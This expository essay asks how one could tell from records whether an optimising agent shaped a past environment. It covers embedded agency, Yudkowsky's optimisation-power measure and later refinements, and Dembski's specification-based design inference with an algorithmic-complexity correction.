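# Detecting from records whether an optimising agent has shaped its past environment

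## The question and the ideas it needs

Detecting past agency means working out, from the traces a period has left, whether anything in it was pursuing a goal. Archaeologists face one version of this problem when they ask whether a person or a river chipped a stone, and they can draw on a great deal of knowledge about people. In the general problem, we have a record of some part of the world but no idea what sort of agent might have been in it, and we have to work out what would count as a sign of one.

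A reader posting as Shmi asked roughly that question in a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The thread followed a post by So8res (2014), *New paper from MIRI*, announcing a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice a good one. In that report, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) sought a precise account of how to identify the best action open to an agent that is itself part of the world it acts on. Shmi asked instead about events already over: "Can you tell if a decision-theoretic agent was at work?" If so, what signs would show it?

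Another reader replied that the search has to be for improbable results, the kind that would seldom come about without an agent, rather than impossible ones. An agent that is part of its environment has to obey the environment's rules, just as a landslide does. When somebody lifts a stone onto a wall, for example, no step breaks the laws of physics. A complete record would therefore be consistent with those laws whether or not an agent was present.

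The replier had doubts about this answer. Judging what is improbable without agents may already require a way to detect agents. The best sign the replier could offer was a small part of the environment affecting a large part, and an agent that was too weak to change anything, or was content with things as they were, would go undetected.

Shmi gave two reasons for looking backwards. The first is that a finished record doesn't change and can be wound back and forth like a video, so studying it ought to be easier than predicting the future. The second, much bolder reason is that agency should be detectable in retrospect, because otherwise it is not agency. This comes close to making traces part of the definition of agency, and someone who thinks an agent could act without leaving evidence will reject it.

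Shmi also assumed, for simplicity, that the agent does not care about evading detection, and ruled out relying on familiar human artefacts such as spears or cars. Anyone who finds a spear already knows that people make spears, so they can infer a maker without explaining which features of the spear indicate one. When another commenter proposed working out what an ideally rational agent would have done, Shmi answered that optimal choice was irrelevant and that any forensic sign of agency would do.

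### Agents inside the world

Most formal theory of agents describes an agent that could never appear in a record of its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve and has no controller. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it, and she is made of the same sort of pieces as everything around her.

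Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the standard mathematical ideal of an agent, is an Alexei, meaning an agent separate from its environment. It weighs every environment that a computer could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it does not fit inside any of the environments it reasons about. Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world she acts on and subject to the same laws.

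A log of Alexei's game would have one column of button presses and another of screens, and a reader looking for a mind would start with the button presses. A record of Emmy's world has no separate column for actions. Her movements are recorded along with all the others, and she is made of the same material as everything around her, so examining that material wouldn't identify her either. Her behaviour will also contain mistakes, because she works from a rough model, so a reader who expects flawless behaviour will miss her.

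It is also difficult to say what choice means here. Demski and Garrabrant describe which action Emmy takes as "just another fact about the environment". She takes only one action, so it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than ones that never happened. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same puzzle when they ask which actions a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic world "could have" taken, given that it will select exactly one. The puzzle also applies to records, because a record holds a single history. Anyone who wants to compare that history with alternatives has to get them from a source other than the record.

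### A row of pebbles

For example, eight pebbles might lie in a line on a beach, in increasing order of size from left to right, with nobody in sight.

A *record* is a present state, a log or a recording that carries information about past events. The row of pebbles is a record, and so is a photograph of it. The physicist James Hartle uses a stricter definition in *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History*, where present data hold a record of an event if the probability of the event, given those data, is close to one. The event can also be in the future, so the earth's present position and velocity are a record of its future positions. By Hartle's standard, the row is presumably a record that the pebbles lay in this order a minute ago. But whether it is a record of an agent is the question in dispute, so the looser definition is more useful here.

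Records also differ in how they came to exist. George Ellis, in *The arrow of time and the nature of spacetime* (2013), separates passive records from memory records. Passive records are remnants, such as rock strata and fossils, that are simply there and that people learn to interpret. A memory record is a summary of what happened, indexed so that someone can find it again. The pebbles are a passive record. A warden's logbook with an entry about them is a memory record, and it leaves out the footprints if the warden did not think them worth writing down.

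A *preference ordering* is a ranking of outcomes from worst to best by some goal. For the pebbles, one could count the pairs in which the larger stone lies to the left of the smaller, with fewer pairs being better. A perfect row scores 0 and a perfectly reversed row scores 28. One can write down this ranking without supposing that anyone, or anything on the beach, holds that preference.

A *baseline* is the probability distribution over outcomes assuming no agent acted. If every order of eight pebbles is equally likely, each has a probability of 1 in 40,320, including the orders that look unremarkable. Improbability matters only together with a ranking that places the observed outcome above the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore uses both a preference ordering and a measure over the space of outcomes to quantify how well something has hit a target.

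Even in this small case, the baseline is ambiguous. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) calls it the "default distribution" and gives two readings of it, either what one would expect if nobody acted or what one would expect after some default action. Suppose a child made the row. If the child had stayed at home, the pebbles would probably not be in a line. If the child had set them down in a line without looking, their order would be random, which gives the figure of 1 in 40,320 for a sorted row. Under the first reading, a sorted row is far less likely still.

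*Optimisation* is pushing a system towards states that rank high in some ordering, whether or not an agent does the pushing. On the beach, anything that moves the pebbles towards fewer pairs in the wrong order is optimising. Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, reports on its wiki page *Defining optimization* that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and that people tend to feel they know one when they see it.

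An *agent* is a system that selects its actions for their expected effect on some outcome. The child puts the smallest stone at the left because she expects this to lead to a row in order of size. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, contrast a firm that sets a price to maximise its profit with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The firm would change its price if its customers changed, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The child is also an embedded agent, because she is made of ordinary matter and stands on the beach she is rearranging.

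This definition is serviceable but not deep. Kenton and colleagues list seven earlier characterisations of agents, from economics, cybernetics, philosophy and elsewhere, which do not all pick out the same things. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde complain that most definitions rely on words such as "action" and "goal" that need just as much explaining. The same is true of "selects" and "expected" here. Under their stricter definition, an agent must mark itself off as an individual, be the active source of what it does, and regulate its activity by some norm. A living cell can meet those conditions, but many robots do not, because the people who build or watch them set their boundaries and standards of success. The looser definition counts such robots as agents, which suits an inquiry that should not assume in advance what agents are made of.

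### Three questions in one

The question "Was an agent at work?" tends to combine three questions: whether there was optimisation, whether there was an agent, and which part of the world the agent was. Answering yes to one does not answer the next.

Optimisation as defined above does not require an agent. On some shingle beaches, waves sort the stones by size, and if a stone moved out of place drifts back among stones of its own size, that is optimisation. Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* is about this wider class of systems. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states towards a small set of target states, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies because it ends up at the bottom wherever it is dropped. A rock on a beach does not qualify because, although it stays a rock, there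 is no wide range of other states from which it would become one.

The graded shingle also shows that an outcome's improbability depends on the baseline. Yudkowsky speaks of how improbable an outcome is in the absence of optimisation. If that excludes all optimisation, including the sorting action of the waves, a sorted row has a 1 in 40,320 chance. But if it excludes only agents, the waves still sort the stones and a sorted row may be quite ordinary. The first figure is therefore not enough to conclude that a person has been on the beach, because the waves may have sorted the row.

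Another of Flint's examples adds a robot to the valley, with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. Here there is an agent that is easy to identify. If somebody builds a barrier across the slope, a capable robot lifts the ball over it, which gravity would never do. But if no barrier appears, the ball may roll down while the robot stands by, and it will stop in the same place as it would without the robot.

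A system can plainly be optimising even when no one part of it is the optimiser. Flint imagines a tree growing in a sealed region a hundred metres on each side. If a branch is cut off, the tree still grows towards its full size, and if the trunk is cut at the base, the tree sends up a new one. Yet no part of the tree optimises the rest. Even the DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell and the whole tree's supply of water and energy. Flint compares asking which part is responsible to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The comparison is persuasive for trees but less so for the robot, which can be separated fairly cleanly from the ball it moves. Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's proposal leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment, a real gap for anyone trying to trace a past agent.

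It can also be hard to draw a boundary around a built system. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell with a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate designs. On a simulated circuit board, the algorithm would have evolved an oscillating circuit. On real hardware, it turned the circuit tracks on its own motherboard into a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. An investigator who had drawn a boundary around the circuit in advance would have left out the computers that supplied the signal.

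The agent may be outside the part of the world that the record covers. Suppose someone changes a heater so that it cools the room instead of warming it. Kenton and colleagues point out that the thermostat already on the wall will not adapt, so it is not an agent by their definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. A complete log of the room's temperature would then show the effects of an agent that made its decisions outside the room.

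There are five competing accounts of what in a record would be a sign of agency. The first is that the outcome is too good for chance: the row of pebbles ranks so high, and the baseline gives so little probability to anything as good, that something must have been aiming at it. On the second account, the sign is an improbable match to a specification, a pattern such as "in order of size" that can be stated independently of the outcome. On the third, there is evidence of an agent when "someone wanted them in order" explains the record better than any story about waves and slopes. On the fourth, the sign is a small part of the world steering a large one, as one pair of hands might rearrange a whole beach. On the fifth, agency is relative to the observer, so two people with the same photograph but different knowledge and different abilities to calculate could disagree about whether it shows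 an agent's work without either of them being wrong.

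## First view: the outcome is too good to be chance

One reason to suspect an agent is an outcome far better, by some standard, than chance would normally produce. Most arrangements of eight pebbles are a jumble, so a perfect row needs explaining. The cyberneticist Ashby (1956) argued that intelligence is basically selection, like picking one chess move out of all the legal ones. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a way to quantify how selective the choice was.

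The essay's main example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Hardly any of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a vehicle, and most of those that were would serve a driver worse than the Corolla does. Shuffling just the air conditioner's parts would nearly always break it. The Corolla is not the best car that could be made from those atoms, but its designers still had to find one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that are at least this good. The argument therefore doesn't require a flawless result, so it can still apply to an embedded agent that works from a rough model of its world.

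### From a ranking to a number of bits

The calculation, which Yudkowsky set out again six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*, goes like this:

1. Put a measure on the possible outcomes. If there are finitely many and none is likelier than another, counting them will do. Otherwise, use the probabilities in the baseline.
2. Rank the outcomes with a preference ordering.
3. Add up the probability of every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one that happened, including that one.
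4. Take minus the base-two logarithm of the total.

For an outcome *x*, then:

optimisation power of *x* = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the fourth best happens. Four outcomes are at least that good, so the probability of getting one of them by chance is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and the optimisation power is 8 bits. The best outcome would score 10 bits and the worst would score 0. Each extra bit halves this probability, so a one-in-a-million result scores about 20 bits.

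If every order of the pebbles is equally likely, a perfect row scores 15.3 bits. A row with one neighbouring pair swapped scores 12.3 bits, because eight of the 40,320 orders are at least that good (the perfect one and the seven with one such swap).

With 1,024 equally likely outcomes, a random draw still scores about 1.4 bits on average. High scores are rare by chance, however. The probability that a single random draw scores 40 bits or more is at most about one in a trillion.

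### Why a high score is evidence

The main advantage of this approach is that it requires little knowledge of the agent. The calculation uses the outcome, a ranking and a baseline, so an investigator can do it without knowing what the agent was made of, how it reasoned or which of the recorded events were its actions.

Yudkowsky also describes the score as how surprised one would be by the event if there were no optimisation processes around, and concludes that highly optimised events are strong evidence for such processes. Strictly, the score uses the probability of doing at least this well, not the probability of exactly what happened, and the difference matters when someone compares an agent with a rival explanation. A later post, *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), objects that this is only ordinary Bayesian inference applied to a vague phenomenon, and that it doesn't help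 identify the pace of AI development. The objection has little force for someone reading a record, whose task is to infer whether an optimisation process was present.

The measure also doesn't require the agent to do anything physically remarkable. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world survives, and someone who forces it to the safe position without knowing how it was set before. The second law of thermodynamics requires that person to move one bit of disorder somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. The disorder has only moved, but the result is still an improvement in a ranking where the switch matters and the photon doesn't.

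An investigator can sometimes detect optimisation without knowing its ultimate purpose. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery in space whose cables are flexible superconductors that carry large currents at high temperatures. The cables are an astonishingly good solution to the problem of moving electricity, and an investigator could recognise this without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for, because many different goals call for moving power.

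Repetition can also strengthen the case. If ten separate beaches each have a perfect row, and the rows are independent, the bits add up to 153, and the probability of ten perfect rows is one in 2¹⁵³. But adding scores is misleading when the results are middling. A hundred random draws from 1,024 outcomes would total about 144 bits by luck alone, so a total means little unless it is compared with what luck would give over the same number of draws.

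A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed a different oddity, which is that a machine scores 3 bits for solving an eight-state puzzle once and 6 for solving it twice, although it hasn't become any stronger. The reader suggested separating the optimisation a system exerts on one occasion, which is all a record shows, from the amount it could be expected to exert in general.

The argument so far resembles one that creationists make, and Yudkowsky says audiences often point this out. Creationists argue that shaking a box of atoms would be very unlikely to produce a working rabbit. Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because natural selection, unlike shaking a box, keeps useful mutations and builds on them over billions of years. A high score is therefore evidence against blind chance, but an investigator can't tell from it whether an agent or a process such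 as natural selection produced the outcome.

### Objections from the original discussion

A reader called Toby raised the best-known difficulty in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, with two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In one, no two consecutive bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the string has to be a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Toby reckoned that millions of times as many strings would qualify, so a song scores less. Yet a few lines of code can print ten million zeros, and writing a good song takes far more work. (If the songs outnumber the constant strings by a million to one, incidentally, a song loses only about 20 bits out of ten million, so the two tasks come out practically level.)

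Yudkowsky replied that the easy task looks easy because Toby can see a short program that solves it, which he invented without noticing any effort. A mind that couldn't see the shortcut might have to struggle with each bit and find songs easy. Anyone guessing at random, and told only whether each guess was right, would find the constant string harder to hit. Yudkowsky therefore treats impressiveness to humans as a more complicated idea that one has to build from optimisation power. He adds that it is more natural to talk about optimisation when there are several problems, because with only one, stating the goal may take as long as stating the output.

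As a defence of the measure, I think most readers would grant this. As a guide to records it leaves a serious gap.

Random guessing is seldom the only alternative explanation to an agent. Ten million zeros in a log most likely come from a dead sensor or a blank tape, yet the measure gives them almost ten million bits because its baseline is fair coin flips.

The same problem appears in *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 LessWrong discussion. One commenter compares finding the number that brings a sum to a given total with finding true-or-false settings that give a logical formula a required value. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, and their solutions then get the same score. But the sum needs only subtraction, while large cases of the logical problem can defeat powerful computers. The score therefore reflects how small the target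 was, and very little of the skill needed to hit it.

Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether the principle of least action would count as infinitely intelligent. Action is a quantity physicists calculate for a whole path by adding up the difference between kinetic and potential energy along the way. In the simplest cases, a body moving between two points in a fixed time follows the path with the least action. The commenter couldn't predict the paths of several bodies pulling on one another, but could see afterwards that each path had less action than any they would have come up with. The real path ranks above a continuous infinity of others by action, so its score has no upper limit.

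Some people have seriously drawn this conclusion. In *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, Veldman (2023) discusses how people have seen the principle as a remnant of purpose in Enlightenment physics. Veldman argues that this metaphysics fell because nobody could model it coherently in mathematics, not because philosophical argument or experiment refuted it.

Yudkowsky's post answers this by also requiring that there be no better description that avoids talk of optimisation. A planet fails this condition because the equations of motion give its position at every moment. The condition seems right, but it means that a high score isn't enough by itself.

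The same commenter also described an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI can score at most slightly less than one bit, because a tossed coin fails to land heads slightly more than half the time anyway (it might land on its edge). The limit holds even if the AI vaporises the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, to power an endless search for evidence that the coin survived.

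The alien cables suggest that an investigator can get round this problem by scoring the AI against a goal other than its own. Very few arrangements of matter around a star capture as much starlight as a Dyson sphere, so the sphere would score very highly on that measure even though the coin does not. The objection has more force against an agent that simply turns the coin over and leaves, because the only evidence is then one bit, and chance would produce the same result half the time.

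### Taking account of how much better

A ranking shows that one outcome is better than another but not by how much. Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, thought this made a measure based only on ranking incomplete. Suppose two processes each reach an outcome in the top one per cent. Both get the same score, even if the outcomes ranked higher are only slightly better in the first case and vastly better in the second.

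Altair therefore turned to utility, which assigns each outcome a number so that an agent choosing between gambles prefers the one with the higher average, called expected utility. Altair proposed measuring optimisation at each moment by dividing the rate of change of expected utility by the absolute value of expected utility. The score is positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. A constant positive score means exponential growth, which Altair considered natural for processes that improve themselves.

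Altair was openly unsure about the formula and found its absolute value ad hoc. The formula also depends on where the utility scale starts. A rise from 10 to 11 counts as a tenth, but adding 90 to every utility makes it a rise from 100 to 101, which counts as a hundredth, even though the agent's choices would be the same. Altair tentatively defended the formula by suggesting that zero might have a real meaning, namely having no resources and so being unable to do anything.

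MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, approached the question from the other end, by writing down what a good measure should satisfy. Their measure compares the baseline with the probabilities that result from an action, given a utility function. They wanted six things:

- *Continuity*: small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes in the score.
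- *Invariance under positive scaling*: multiplying every utility by the same positive number makes no difference.
- *Invariance under translation*: adding the same number to every utility makes no difference.
- *Zero for unchanged expected utility*: an action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
- *Strict monotonicity*: an action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
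- *Convex-linearity*: if an agent picks between two actions at random, the score of the mixture is the matching average of their separate scores.

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the possible results of an action, fails several of these conditions. The counterexample to strict monotonicity has three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, each with a baseline probability of one third. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of the worst and the best scores higher, at 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is 2, which is less than the 2.33 expected from doing nothing.

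In the same example, doing nothing averages 0.72 bits, which is more than the agent gets for securing the middle outcome every time. Over a hundred occasions, the agent would total about 58 bits, while doing nothing would total about 72 on average. An investigator who compared only the totals from the records would see no sign of the agent, although a hundred middle outcomes in a row would be extremely unlikely by chance.

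It turns out that the six conditions together leave little room for anything new. By convex-linearity, the score of an action must be an average of scores for individual outcomes. By strict monotonicity, those outcome scores must rank every gamble in the same order as the utilities do. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then applies: two sets of numbers that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their scale and starting point. So the outcome scores are just the utilities, stretched and shifted. The zero condition fixes the shift, which leaves

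score = (expected utility after the action − expected utility in the baseline) ÷ *c*

where *c* is a positive scaling factor that can depend on the baseline and the preferences. If *c* is the gap between the best and worst utilities, the safe action in the example scores 0.17 and the gamble scores −0.08. That is the right way round, but it is only expected utility in different units.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had a seventh, informal condition, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it shouldn't merely repeat expected utility. They don't claim that meeting all seven conditions is impossible, since a subtler choice of *c* might still be interesting, but they call their result moderately strong evidence that it is.

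One could also question the conditions. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* imagined someone who wants to maximise income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, even though the robbery may be much harder. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit. That may be reasonable for judging an agent, but for detecting one from its traces, a measure of how hard the result was to bring about is more useful.

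Scott Garrabrant's proposal, presented in the same post, drops convex-linearity. It uses a measure of disturbance, which is how far an action moves the probabilities away from the baseline, whatever the goal. The score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high. The post measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of the baseline probability times the base-two logarithm of the ratio of baseline to new probability.

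Take a fair coin and an agent that wants heads and raises its probability to 90 per cent. The score is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits

The score is 2.3 bits at 99 per cent, 4.0 at 99.9 per cent and infinite at certainty. The score therefore keeps rising as an agent makes a coin safer, which partly answers the objection about the AI and its single toss.

Taking the smallest sufficient disturbance also excludes wasted effort. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and start with equal probabilities, and an action changes those probabilities to 10, 70 and 20 per cent. The disturbance is about 0.47 bits, but expected utility rises only from 1 to 1.1. Moving about five percentage points from the worst outcome to the best would have produced the same increase with a disturbance of about 0.01 bits, so the score is 0.01. If an action lowers expected utility, its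 score is minus the smallest disturbance needed to return expected utility to the baseline.

Garrabrant's measure satisfies the other five conditions and is, in theory, the most attractive of these proposals. But it is awkward to use on a record, because it applies to probabilities and has no separate score for a single outcome. If an investigator sees one toss land heads and treats heads as having been certain, the score is infinite, even if the toss was just lucky. To use the measure properly, the investigator would need enough similar cases to estimate how often the supposed agent achieves its goal.

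### What the record leaves out

All these measures need a preference ordering or a utility function. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that a mind didn't want exactly the random-looking string of heads and tails produced by 30 coin flips. That string scores 30 bits in a ranking that puts it first, but so would any other string in a ranking made to fit it. Choosing the goal after seeing the outcome can make anything look optimised, so the view that looks for an independent description restricts which goals are allowed.

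Trying every possible goal doesn't help. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* suggested it, but saw at once that everyone would then appear to have the goal of making sure the laws of physics hold, and to achieve it perfectly. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a similar problem about the world-saving switch, asking whether another mind might see only the photon of waste heat and conclude that a photon maximiser had hit the switch by accident.

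Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to infer the preferences and the rest to test them. He says that most things people usefully describe as optimisers have preferences that last longer than the gaps between observations. This method works better on a long record than on a single row of pebbles. The measure also requires preferences that form a consistent ranking. It doesn't apply if one gene variant beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first, because none of them ranks highest.

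A long record contains a series of states, which the investigator has to combine into one score. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that a bare ranking of states allows only operations such as taking the worst, best or median state. Averaging would require knowing how much better one state is than another. The investigator must also choose which of the permitted operations to use.

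The baseline also has to come from somewhere else. Altair could not work out how to specify the possible states of the world "in the absence of" an optimisation process. The matter that makes up the process could be gone, or it could be there but inactive, and it is unclear what inactivity would mean for evolution or a forest fire. The score depends on the baseline. If waves on the beach leave half of all rows of pebbles perfectly sorted, the score drops from 15.3 bits to one.

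## Second view: the pattern matches an independent description

Any long record is very improbable in its exact details. Any particular sequence of a hundred fair coin tosses, for example, has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. Ranking the outcomes doesn't help if someone has fitted the ranking to the result. On the second view, therefore, an improbable outcome is a sign of agency only if it also matches a *specification*, a pattern that one can state without deriving it from the outcome.

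The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski developed this view in *The Design Inference* (1998). He is a leader of the intelligent design movement, which holds that living things show evidence of a designer. Biologists reject the use of his method against evolution, and the National Center for Science Education, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, lists fifteen extensive critiques from 2001 to 2007. The statistical method should be judged separately from that use, because it also applies to ballots, exam papers and pebbles, and part of it is correct.

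### Ruling out law, then chance

Dembski's procedure, the "explanatory filter", takes three kinds of explanation in a fixed order. Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, in *How Not to Detect Design*, their 1999 review of the book, lay it out roughly like this:

1. If the event was highly probable, accept *regularity*, meaning that some law or lawlike process produced it.
2. If it wasn't, work out how probable the event would be by chance. If that probability is low enough and the event fits a specification, reject chance. Otherwise, accept chance.
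3. If regularity and chance have both gone, accept *design*.

The investigator never asks what a designer would have been likely to do. This appeals to anyone who has no idea what sort of agent to expect, but it also causes most of the view's problems.

Dembski's main example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey who decided which party came first on the ballot, a position that gives a party an edge. Caputo put the Democrats first in 40 of 41 elections. He insisted that he had drawn the order from an urn that gave both parties the same chance, but the judges didn't believe him.

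A fair urn gives every exact sequence of 41 results a probability of 1 in 2.2 trillion, including the ones nobody would look at twice, so the exact sequence isn't what counts against Caputo. The specification is "Democrats first at least 40 times", which anyone who knew his party could have written down before the first election. One sequence with no exceptions fits it, and so do 41 sequences with a single exception:

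P(at least 40 of 41) = 42/2⁴¹ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹

That is about 1 in 52 billion, or 35.6 bits. The 35.6 bits equal the optimisation power of the result if we rank the possible results by how often the Democrats came first. The second view adds a reason to use that ranking rather than any other.

Regularity is harder to rule out than it seems. Fitelson and colleagues imagine Caputo innocently spinning a roulette wheel on which 00 means "Republican" and every other number means "Democrat". An American wheel has 38 pockets, so this one would have about a 71 per cent chance of putting the Democrats first in at least 40 of 41 elections. The innocent wheel therefore fits the record very well. Dembski excludes it because people know that officials don't honestly choose such devices, but that knowledge doesn't come from the 41 results.

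The same review objects that Dembski classifies the three Caputo stories as regularity (he spins a wheel), chance (he tosses a fair coin) and design (he favours his own party), although an intelligent agent is at work in all three. This is a fair objection to Dembski's labels, but it matters less for detecting optimising agents, because only the cheating Caputo chose the order of names for its expected effect on the vote.

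### What makes a pattern independent

The second edition of the book, which Dembski wrote with Winston Ewert (2023), has Mount Rushmore on its cover as an example of a design inference that people make without effort. The four carved heads match portraits that existed before the carving began. *Dembski and Ewert wish upon a star* (2024), a review of the new edition, points out that the Lakota had called the mountain Six Grandfathers, and asks whether that name reflects a design inference too. Loose resemblances are easy to find, so a theory of specification needs criteria for how close a match must be and how independent the pattern must be.

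In 1998 Dembski set out conditions for this. The background knowledge behind the pattern must not change the probability of the event if chance produced it. Knowing that Caputo was a Democrat meets this condition because it wouldn't change the odds of a fair draw, but having read the results doesn't. The investigator must also be able to construct the pattern from that knowledge, and the pattern must cover what happened. The event that the pattern describes must also be improbable.

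Fitelson and colleagues show that the conditions about constructing the pattern and covering the event exclude nothing. An investigator can meet them by writing out every possible count, from "no Democrats first" to "41 Democrats first", because one of them must be right. Even a tautology such as "one party or the other came first each time" meets them. Fitelson and colleagues add that what people can construct depends on their language and computing methods, which are irrelevant to whether Caputo cheated.

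### How improbable is improbable enough

Dembski's threshold depends on how many opportunities an event has had. If Jones wins a 10,000-ticket lottery with one ticket, that is no reason to suspect Jones, because lotteries happen all the time. When an event has probability *p* on each occasion and there are *n* occasions in the history of the universe, the probability that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Dembski rejects chance as an explanation only if that probability is below a half. For Jones's win, it passes a half after about 6,900 draws, while for Caputo's result it would take some 36 billion officials with 41 elections each.

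Since *n* is often anybody's guess, Dembski also offers a universal bound, from three deliberately generous figures:

- 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe
- 10⁴⁵ changes of state that a particle can undergo in a second
- 10²⁵ seconds for the universe to last

Their product is 10¹⁵⁰. Dembski argues that there can't be more agents than particles, or more acts of specifying than changes of state, so at most 10¹⁵⁰ specified events can ever occur. Halving the corresponding probability gives a threshold of 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵⁰, or about 499 bits. A run of 500 heads passes it. Caputo's 35.6 bits fall far short, so judges who relied on the universal bound could not have rejected his story.

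Fitelson and colleagues call the reasoning behind the bound fallacious. They argue that the number of patterns creatures write down has no bearing on how probable events are, and that those creatures could have an excellent theory under which some of the events they describe are less probable than the bound allows. They also find *n* hopelessly vague, because it is unclear whether the other occasions must be lotteries, have exactly 10,000 tickets, or have winners called Jones.

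Part of the idea still works if we treat the bound as a correction for making many guesses. Suppose people state at most *N* patterns in advance, and each has a probability below 1/(2*N*) of occurring by chance. Then the probability that at least one occurs by chance is below a half. This is sound, but a half is not a small probability. The same threshold also applies to every pattern, whether its description is three words long or a page of conditions.

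### Putting a price on the pattern

A better scheme gives short descriptions a large allowance and long ones a small allowance. Fix a programming language before looking at the record. The *description length* of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. If P is the baseline, define a score:

score of *x* = −log₂ P(*x*) − K(*x*)

The left-hand term is the improbability of the record in bits, and K(*x*) is the price of describing it. The useful fact is that, if the baseline is true,

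P(score of at least *m* bits) ≤ 2⁻ᵐ

The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose a language in which no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one.
2. Feed the computer a stream of fair coin tosses as its program. A particular program of length L turns up at the start with probability 2⁻ᴸ. No two programs can both turn up there, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. In particular, the sum of 2^(−K(*x*)) over all strings *x* is at most 1.
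3. If *x* scores at least *m*, then rearranging the definition gives P(*x*) ≤ 2⁻ᵐ × 2^(−K(*x*)).
4. Add this up over every string that scores at least *m*. The total probability is at most 2⁻ᵐ times a sum that cannot exceed 1.

The inequality holds for any baseline. If the baseline is *computable*, meaning that a program can calculate its probabilities, an investigator can calculate the score's left-hand term, and no score falls below zero by much more than the length of a program for the baseline. Scores for records that came from the baseline therefore cluster around zero.

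A run of 100 heads from a fair coin has 100 bits of improbability. If a program that prints 100 heads takes 20 bits, the score is 80, and a fair coin would score that high at most once in about 10²⁴ attempts. A jumbled sequence of 100 tosses is just as improbable, but a program that prints it usually has to contain the whole sequence, which takes 100 bits or more, so the score is zero or less. The same reasoning answers Yudkowsky's worry about a mind that wanted one random-looking string of 30 tosses, because the 30 bits needed to state the goal cancel the string's 30 bits of improbability.

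The brute-force trick also fails now, because someone who lists all 2.2 trillion ballot sequences still needs 41 bits to say which one happened. The tautology is short, but it picks out no particular outcome. Jones's lottery win raises no suspicion either, because singling him out from 10,000 ticket-holders takes 13.3 bits, which equals the improbability of his win. If Jones turns out to be the organiser's only cousin, a shorter phrase identifies him, and some of the 13.3 bits of improbability are left over.

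A program can describe Caputo's record with the rule "Democrats first, except once" and the number of the exceptional election, which takes 5.4 bits. If the rule takes 10 bits, the score is 25.6, and a fair urn would score that high in at most about one in 50 million careers. This is much less extreme than 1 in 52 billion, but it doesn't require trusting that the pattern came before the results.

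No general method finds the shortest program for a string, so nobody can calculate K(*x*) exactly. But the length of any program that prints the record is an upper limit on K(*x*). If a shorter program exists, the true score is higher than the investigator's estimate, so the error is on the side of caution.

The choice of language is more awkward. Switching languages changes description lengths by a limited number of bits, which hardly matters for a run of 500 heads but can decide the result for a row of eight pebbles. A sorted row has 15.3 bits of improbability. If "in order of size" takes 10 bits, the score is 5.3 and the bound is 1 in 39, which is suggestive at best. If it takes 16, the score is below zero. Twenty sorted pebbles, at 61 bits, would score high in either case. The language has to be chosen before anyone sees the record, because otherwise someone could invent one that gives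 the whole record a one-bit name.

### Specified complexity

Dembski originally called the combination *complex specified information*. Shallit (2002), reviewing a later Dembski book, explains that an event has it roughly if it matches a pattern that is improbable and that one can describe from background knowledge. The 2023 edition replaced this with *algorithmic specified complexity*, which is the score above except that the program may also use a context, such as a dictionary or a list of the organiser's relatives, that does not count towards the program's length. The same proof works as long as the investigator fixes the context in advance.

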